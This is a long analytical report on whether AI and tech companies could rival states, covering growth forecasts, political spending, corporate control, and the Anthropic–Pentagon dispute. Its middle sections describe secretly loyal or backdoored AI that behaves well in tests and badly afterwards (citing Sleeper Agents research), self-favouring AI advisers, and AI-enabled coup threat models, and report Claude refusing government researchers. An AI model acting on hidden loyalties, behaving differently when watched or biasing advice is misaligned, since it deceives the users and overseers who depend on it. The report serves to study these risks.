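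Kokotajlo thinks a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps only months, could overtake everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He says a company might do the same by selling software, medicines and entertainment, and spending the money on raw materials and labour for its own robot economy. Once that economy was large enough, the company would no longer need customers.

Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying a working product is easier than inventing one. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be far too slow. Davidson accepted that this was plausible, but thought rivals could still catch up if the leader needed many more years to build its industry after its software stopped improving quickly. They disagree mainly about how much the leader could build before then. Neither has much direct evidence, and Kokotajlo describes his forecast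 of industrial growth as an extremely unconfident guess.

### What economists expect

Most economists expect nothing like this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5% a year, only slightly above official projections.

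The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also covered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Economists gave this a 14% chance. Their median forecast for growth in this scenario was 3.5% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in 20 years. They pointed out that power plants and factories take years to build, and that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

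Other growth forecasts vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which works out at an extra 0.12% a year, with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30% a year or more. An economy growing 30% a year takes more than two and a half years to double, while capital that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

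Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. Binder estimates physical production, while the economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces. As robots make steel and cars cheaper, these goods count for less in GDP, and services that people still provide count for more. Production of steel or drones could therefore grow much faster than GDP. A company that wanted power over states would care more about drone production than about GDP. But the economists' point about how long factories take to build applies to physical production too.

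### How large the companies are today

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five large technology companies at up to $828 billion. Together, then, five companies are investing slightly less in a year than the $1 trillion that Davidson's single company starts with. Most of their money is going into data centres, which can't make steel or robots.

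They are also running short of their own money. *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had $187 billion left from their operations after investment in 2025, but expect a shortfall of $93 billion in 2026. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's summary of a Financial Times report. The 2027 figure is nearly 15 times the company's 2025 revenue. Companies that spend on this scale depend on lenders and shareholders, who can stop providing money if they lose confidence.

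Large states still have much bigger budgets than big technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX had combined revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. At that rate, they would take in about $2.6 trillion a year, while the US federal government alone spends about $7 trillion. Their combined profit would be about $570 billion a year, less than the United States spends on its armed forces. But Amazon alone plans to invest more in 2026 than most countries produce in a year.

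A company's revenue isn't equivalent to a country's GDP either, because revenue includes the value of everything the company buys from others. If a company buys $400 billion of goods and services and sells its products for $700 billion, it adds $300 billion to GDP.

Stock-market value is even less suitable for such comparisons. If investors expect a company to earn $50 billion a year forever and want a 5% return, they will pay $1 trillion for it. If they later want 6%, its value falls to about $830 billion, even though its factories and profits haven't changed. In October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, slightly more than SpaceX's total value, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026). World output did not fall by $2 trillion that month. A fair comparison between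 a company's market value and the American economy would have to value all future American output. At 20 times a year's output, the multiple in the 5% example, that would be about $636 trillion.

A much larger economy also doesn't guarantee power over other states. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A sufficiently advanced economy might eventually produce a way to disable those weapons. Until then, a company that had outgrown a nuclear-armed state would still have to persuade that state's government, or find another government willing to put pressure on it.

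## Influence inside government and control inside the company

A company can use a state's regulators, laws and army without confronting the state if it can influence the people who control them. One way to try is to help choose those people by paying for election campaigns.

### What political money achieved in 2026

American law limits how much a person can give to a candidate but not to a super PAC, a group that campaigns separately from the candidates it supports. Musk gave $486 million to Republican candidates and committees for the 2026 midterm elections, more than any other donor. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) takes the figure from filings with the Federal Election Commission.

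Two networks of super PACs spent money specifically on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) reports that the network's main super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, $75 million of it from four people: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, which wants stricter rules, is funded in part by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table combines the Musk figures with those in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

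| Donor or network | Spending | Candidates backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | $486 million | 40 (those he backed with at least $100,000) | 2 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

These results mostly reflect which races the donors chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Musk backed Republicans in close races in a year when voters turned against the party. El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) gives a wider count of 106 races in which he or groups he funded supported a candidate. By the morning after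 the election, at least 19 of those candidates had won and 44 had lost.

Musk's largest expenditure was at least $215 million in support of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. Paxton got just under 43% of the vote, and his opponent used Musk's spending to attack him. Paxton might have done even worse without the money, but Musk said afterwards that in hindsight he would have spent less.

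The AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost the primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, but New York still had his law. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then publicly supported state AI regulation.

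Campaign donations do help donors get a hearing. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group described the attendees as donors.

Companies also pay lobbyists to make their case to officials between elections. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 61% in a year. The three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months,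 according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These are tiny sums for companies that invest over $100 billion a year. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argue that if campaign contributions reliably bought policy, companies would give far more than they do.

Access is most useful for blocking a law, because a bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages. Passing a law is harder, as the AI industry found when several large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump, who was friendly to the industry, gave the companies part of what Congress had refused by ordering the Justice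 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

After Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, Trump had him lead a team that cut staff and contracts across the government, including at agencies that regulated Musk's companies. Musk left after about four months, and Congress then passed a budget bill that he had publicly attacked.

Election results can't show how much goodwill, if any, Musk's donations bought from the administration. The FCC approved most of SpaceX's million-satellite plan three weeks after the midterms, but its chairman might have supported the plan without the donations. The donations also made enemies among Democrats, who won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey as promising technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests.

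### Officials who depend on a company's systems

A new Congress can ignore the people who donated to the last one, but it can't quickly replace the software that government agencies use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates AI companies' influence over government as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse.

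Companies have encouraged this dependence with low prices. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer within a week. Agencies may find it hard to leave when such offers end. In 2021 Microsoft offered them free upgrades to its security software for a limited time, and ProPublica reported in 2024 that they began paying afterwards because switching would have been costly and disruptive.

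A supplier in this position can raise its prices or threaten to leave, and an AI supplier may also influence what officials think their options are. If a minister asks the AI for five possible responses to a border clash, she will probably choose one of the five. The fictional Apex AI gets its way by influencing officials like this, without having to threaten anyone.

Officials can trust a company's faulty system for years despite good evidence against it, as happened at the British Post Office. From 1999 this state-owned company used Fujitsu's accounting software, Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran those branches. Many of them said the software was wrong, but the Post Office didn't accept this until after it lost in the High Court in 2019. Fujitsu did not choose these outcomes and gained nothing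 obvious from them, so the case doesn't show that a company can use officials' trust to get what it wants.

A government can protect itself by using several suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so it had other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over military uses of AI. Officials can also use one company's model to check another's analysis.

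This works while the models are about equally good. If one company's AI were far ahead, as in Cotra's scenario, a weaker model might be unable to check its analysis. An agency also needs to keep its data and working methods in a form that other suppliers can use, or its substitution time will be long however many contracts it has signed.

### Advice that favours its maker

American Airlines once owned Sabre, a booking system that many travel agents used to compare flights. Sabre listed American's flights ahead of rivals' flights, even when those were more convenient, and agents booked most tickets from the first screen. Rival airlines noticed they were losing bookings and complained, and regulators banned the practice in 1984.

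An AI adviser could favour its maker without anyone intending it to. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, found that models such as GPT-4 tended to rate their own summaries of news articles above others that people considered equally good. If a ministry used a model with this bias to compare contract bids, a company that had used the same model to write its bid might have an advantage.

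Suppose a ministry awards 200 contracts a year, and a company would win 30% of them on merit. It would expect to win 60, but the number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5

If biased advice won the company four more contracts of $50 million each, they would be worth $200 million, but nobody could detect the bias from the company's contract total. The ministry could test the adviser by giving it the same bids with the companies' names swapped. If it kept favoring the bid with its maker's name on it, the bias would soon become obvious.

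This kind of advice works best on decisions that nobody else examines closely. A minister deciding whether to go to war will hear from generals, allies and political opponents, so a company would need to influence many of them as well. The test with swapped names relies on the adviser behaving the same way in tests as in real work.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for someone else, like a spy in an intelligence agency. It might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. A human spy sees only some of an agency's files, but one AI model could do the work of thousands of officials, and every copy would have the same loyalty.

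In Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create an AI system with secret loyalties. Today this would take a lot of technical work, and employees would probably notice. If AI systems did the company's research, its head could order them to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army might buy a model many generations later and test it thoroughly without finding the loyalty.

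Experiments have shown parts of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in their instructions, and then do something harmful. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and some of it taught the models to hide it better.

Detection has had some success too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and both used models much weaker than the ones Forethought worries about.

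A ministry that rents a model usually has only a customer's access to it. The ministry might also lack the skill to detect a secret loyalty that more advanced AI had hidden in the model, especially if no other company could check the supplier's work. But AI could improve both concealment and detection, and Forethought does not claim to know which will improve faster.

A company would also need very precise control over its models, which xAI did not have over Grok in 2025. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise when to act, avoid acting too early and behave normally for everyone else, perhaps for years, because an obvious mistake by one copy could expose them all.

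### When nobody has to agree

Secret loyalty is one of three risk factors in Forethought's paper. The second is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, such as soldiers or officials designed to put a president's orders above the law. The third is exclusive access to abilities that would help someone seize power, such as finding flaws in other people's computers. Each can make the others more likely. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best research AI could use it to create secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

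The paper's central point is that rulers have always needed many people who could refuse to obey. In March 1920, troops trying to overthrow Germany's elected government occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days, although his troops still held the capital. He might have stayed in power if AI systems that obeyed him had been running the ministries, the bank and the power stations.

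A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plan needs n people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is:

0.99ⁿ

A plan that needs few people is much easier to keep secret. If each person involved independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that nobody does is 82% with 20 people and less than 1% with 500. In practice, people influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and exposing a plan doesn't always stop it.

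People often obey unlawful or cruel orders. The East India Company's Indian soldiers conquered much of India for it before many of them rebelled in 1857. AI systems could in principle be a better check on such orders than people, because developers could train them to refuse illegal orders, and they would have no salary or family to lose.

Relying on this has two problems. First, courts, presidents and legislatures sometimes disagree about what is legal, especially during a constitutional crisis, and somebody has to decide in advance whom the AI should obey. Second, 500 copies of the same model would probably all make the same choice, so they would count as one person in the calculation. If the model had a 1% chance of refusing, the plan would have a 99% chance of going ahead.

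Only some of these risk factors help companies. If an army's AI systems openly put the president first, the president gains power, and the company that made the systems may become easier to control. A company gains power over the state mainly if the systems secretly serve the company, or if it keeps better systems for itself. Forethought also stresses that AI systems' loyalties matter only once governments or armies use AI widely in important roles.

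Plotters can carry out a coup without controlling the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Buying military AI from several suppliers therefore helps only if the other suppliers' systems could and would stop the one that had gone wrong. Even a successful coup would give a company control of only one state. To steer world outcomes, the company would still have to use that state's power against other states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

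### Who can overrule the head of the company?

So far, this report has described each company as if it had a single will. How accurate that is depends partly on who can vote out the company's leaders. The table compares SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which went public that November, with Microsoft, where shareholders have votes in proportion to the shares they own, as is usual.

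| | SpaceX | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How votes work | Class B shares have ten votes each, and public shares have one | One share held by the founders has 50.1% of the vote, and public shares divide 49.9% | Every share has one vote |
| Who chooses most directors | Musk, through his Class B shares | An independent trust | All shareholders, every year |
| Who can remove the chief executive | Class B shareholders, which in practice means Musk | The board | The board |

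Fortune (2026) puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at about 82.4% after the sale. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that he will control the outcome of anything that needs shareholders' approval. Founders of technology companies often keep a majority of the votes, but SpaceX's rule about removing its chief executive is unusual. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that boards normally decide whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

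Anthropic divides control among more people. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's seven co-founders decide together how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. If a majority of them can't agree, their votes split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three of the other founders, who include his sister Daniela, the company's president. The founders' special vote ends if fewer than three of them are in the arrangement for 90 days.

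The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace the directors it elects with people who will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he expects the founders to keep running the company as long as enough of them stay.

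Microsoft's shareholders have shown they can put pressure on its leaders. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct, which owned less than 1% of Microsoft, pressed for changes. That August the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced he would retire, and Microsoft agreed to let ValueAct have a board seat. Ballmer said the decision to retire was his own.

Shareholders are a useful check on a leader who wastes their money or pursues private ambitions. They have less reason to object if the company profits by pressuring a foreign government. ITT's chairman, for example, spoke openly to shareholders about his lobbying against Allende.

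### Staff who refuse

Employees can sometimes change a company's course without any voting power. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

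In 2026 Greg Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. He had given the same amount earlier that year.

Staff can also protect a chief executive from the board that oversees him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff.

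Musk has faced less resistance at SpaceX. In 2022 some employees circulated an open letter criticising his public behaviour, and the company fired several of those involved. The claim that a company doesn't act as one person is fairly convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic but weaker for SpaceX, where Musk controls the votes and has removed critics. He still needs engineers to carry out his decisions. The engineer he reportedly told to cut Starlink's coverage in Ukraine in 2022 could have refused or told the public.

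Employees have this power because they are hard to replace, so automation would weaken it. If a team could do its old work with 60% of its people, as OpenAI's researchers implied when they estimated the value of their coding agents, a walkout by the other 40% would no longer stop that work. A company might also use AI for the most sensitive tasks first, so that employees had no chance to refuse them and never learned what the company was doing.

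The check that employees provide would not weaken steadily as their number fell, however. If only 20 people could run a company's systems, each would be harder to replace than one engineer among 2,000, and two or three resignations might stop the work. But they would also be well paid, carefully chosen and easy to watch. The check would disappear only when the head of the company needed none of them, and even then the data centres would need electricity, land and government permission.

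## What states can do to a company

A government can cut off a data centre's electricity, cancel a satellite operator's licence or arrest a chief executive. Companies exist under laws that states make, and their staff, ground stations and bank accounts are nearly all on some state's territory. This power is the strongest objection to the idea that a company could steer world outcomes. Wealth, popular apps and the best AI don't protect a company from it unless the company can also resist the police and the army, or make sure nobody sends them.

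### From licences to force

The table lists the main instruments, from mild to severe.

| Instrument | What the state needs | How fast it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and spectrum | A regulator, and a company that wants to sell legally | At once if the regulator refuses a licence; weeks or months to withdraw one | Starlink can't sell subscriptions in South Africa |
| Procurement | Another supplier | A day to announce, months to carry out | The Pentagon dropped Anthropic in 2026 |
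| Fines | A legal finding, and money within reach | Months to more than ten years | The EU opened a case about Google's shopping results in 2010, fined it €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024 |
| Export controls | Control of something that foreign buyers can't easily get elsewhere | Days to weeks | The US restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 |
| Antitrust | Extensive evidence, and judges who accept it | Years | The US sued Google over search in 2020 and won in 2024, but the judge refused in 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser |
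| Emergency powers | A law that grants them | Days, unless a court objects | President Truman seized American steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months |
| Seizure or forced sale | Legislation, usually compensation, and people who can run the business | Months to years | A US law of April 2024 required the sale of TikTok's American business, which took until January 2026 |
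| Force | Police or soldiers, and willingness to accept the consequences | Hours | France arrested the head of Telegram in August 2024 |

Arrests can work quickly even against a company that has ignored milder pressure. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, had long refused most governments' requests for information about users. A month after French police arrested him, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. A state can also threaten a company's local employees when the executives are out of its reach. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app after the authorities threatened to prosecute their staff in Russia.

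An enemy state can attack a company's data centres without any legal procedure. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. The attacks interrupted Amazon's services, but its data centres elsewhere kept working and nobody gained control of the company. A foreign state would have to attack the United States to stop a large American cloud company by bombing it.

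### Ant Group and X

In October 2020 the Chinese payments and lending company Ant Group was about to sell shares worth around $34 billion, which would have been the largest stock-market offering ever. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had founded the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech criticising financial regulation and accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

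Chinese regulators then ordered Ant to reorganise and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, and that July Ant bought back shares at a price that valued it at about a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

About a billion people used Ant's payment app, but this did not protect Ma, because the government could keep the app running while taking away his control. Dependence on a service protects its owner only if nobody else can run it. The campaign against technology companies also hurt China by frightening private investors. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders, as the government tried to win back their confidence.

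Democracies can act quickly too. In August 2024 X closed its office in Brazil after refusing an order from Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, to block certain user accounts. Moraes then told internet providers to block X nationwide. Starlink at first refused to do so until the court released its frozen bank accounts, but gave in within days, after Brazil's telecoms regulator warned that it could lose its licence. The court took about $3.3 million from X's and Starlink's bank accounts to pay X's fines. X eventually blocked the user accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid what it still owed, and Moraes let it return after 39 days.

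The fines were trivial for a company owned by Elon Musk, the richest person in the world. Losing more than 20 million users, and possibly Starlink's Brazilian business, was much more serious. A small country with few customers would have had less to threaten him with.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States used several of these instruments against Anthropic, one of its leading AI developers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract of July 2025 ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

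That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

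On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a security risk and essential to national security.

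Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and Anthropic runs its models on their chips. If they had followed the announcement literally, Anthropic might have been unable to operate.

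Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, citing two laws. It covered only military work, a narrower scope than he had announced. The Pentagon still wanted a deal, and on 4 March its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
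|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under the first law, while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism |
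| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down its models once they were on the Pentagon's systems, and that the government objected mainly to the company's statements to the press. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

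The Washington judges were more reluctant to interfere during the war with Iran. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing wartime procurement, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so the majority did not require bad intentions. Its concern was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

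The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at another government agency. Lin had given this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the second law also required malicious intent.

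The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on its contracts. Other federal agencies can still buy it, and contractors can use it for unrelated business. In October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

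The Pentagon took just over seven months to replace Claude. It already had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. But Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for organising intelligence, and people familiar with the work told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries the BBC story, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, after missing a deadline at the end of August. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems were not "plug and play".

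Anthropic grew quickly in the meantime. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February. When it went public in November, it ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion in February. Anthropic told the court that the wider restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had asked what the ban meant for them. The court injunction probably limited the damage, so the company's growth doesn't show that it could have withstood everything Hegseth announced.

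People who think states have the upper hand can point out that Trump and Hegseth threatened Anthropic's survival in one afternoon, before any court had heard the case. Anthropic could not retaliate by switching Claude off, because it had handed over finished models to run on the Pentagon's systems. SpaceX, by contrast, runs Starlink itself and can change it at any time. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin's ruling underestimated the danger of relying on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

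Anthropic never agreed to the Pentagon's terms, yet it kept most of its business and the government kept seeking its help. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model during the dispute, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after its staff and the public protested.

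The American government could exclude and punish Anthropic but couldn't direct it. Similarly, SpaceX can disable a drone more easily than it can make Ukraine accept a peace deal. Anthropic couldn't direct the Pentagon either, because the military found other suppliers whose models were nearly as good. If Anthropic had been years ahead, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, use much worse AI or take control of the company.

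### Should the United States nationalise SpaceX?

On 27 October 2026, two weeks after Starshield first slowed down in Ukraine, the economist Robert Reich urged Democrats to prepare to nationalise SpaceX. Reich, who was labour secretary under President Clinton, argued that officials responsible for foreign policy should decide on Ukraine's access to Starlink. The same day Jonathan Last of The Bulwark, a conservative publication that opposes Trump, made a similar case. He said SpaceX would be a danger to national security whoever owned it, and suggested breaking it up or regulating it more strictly as alternatives to nationalisation. Keith (2026) describes both proposals in *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right*.

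Their supporters can also point to SpaceX's rocket launches. Keith reports that several other spacecraft companies had been told these were fully booked until 2028 or 2029, while about 79% of the company's Falcon 9 launches in 2026 carried its own Starlink satellites. Nine senators, including four Republicans, asked for an investigation of the limits on Starshield, but that is far from a majority for seizing the company.

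The first obstacle is compensation, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. SpaceX was worth roughly $2 trillion in October, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Buying only Starlink would cost less, but the government would still depend on SpaceX to launch replacements for the satellites, which last about five years each.

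SpaceX also owns X and Grok, so nationalising the whole company would give the government a social network and a chatbot. Officials could sell these businesses, but they would first have to decide who should own them. If they seized SpaceX because they disliked Musk's politics, he could make the free-speech argument that Anthropic made successfully in California.

A state that takes over a company may run it badly. The US government took control of the country's telephone and telegraph systems in August 1918, raised prices, and returned the systems to their owners a year later. This is weak evidence about how well it would run a satellite network, and the government did manage the Apollo programme. But SpaceX's engineers could resign, and the government would have trouble replacing them.

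Nationalisation would also transfer Musk's power to the president. Some officials told Reuters that the White House ordered the October limits. If they are right, nationalising SpaceX would not have protected Ukraine from them.

### Bremmer and Walt on technology companies

In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), Ian Bremmer argued for treating technology companies as powers in their own right. Segal quotes his claim that they "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. One of Bremmer's examples was that Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Trump was still president, and no court or legislature had ordered the suspensions.

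Stephen Walt, an international relations scholar at Harvard, replied that year in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*. He argued that states would remain dominant because they have armed forces and their citizens' loyalty, and because digital space depends on people and equipment in places that states control.

Later events in Bremmer's example supported Walt's view. Trump won the 2024 election, and in January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. The company had blocked a president's posts, but it could not keep him out of office, and it had good reasons to please him once he had won.

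But Bremmer argued that companies make important decisions that governments don't make for them, which can be true even if companies would not defeat states in a direct confrontation. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, takes a similar view of AI. He accepts that states have strong powers over markets, chips and companies, but points out that a few private companies decide what AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government that learns about a model after its release can punish the company but can no longer influence how the model was made.

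Bremmer changed his emphasis in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), arguing that corporate and state power were merging as American technology leaders gained influence inside government and the Chinese state brought its companies under control. Segal agrees about China, saying the Communist Party is clearly in command there. He takes the Anthropic dispute as a sign that the United States has no settled balance between companies and the state.

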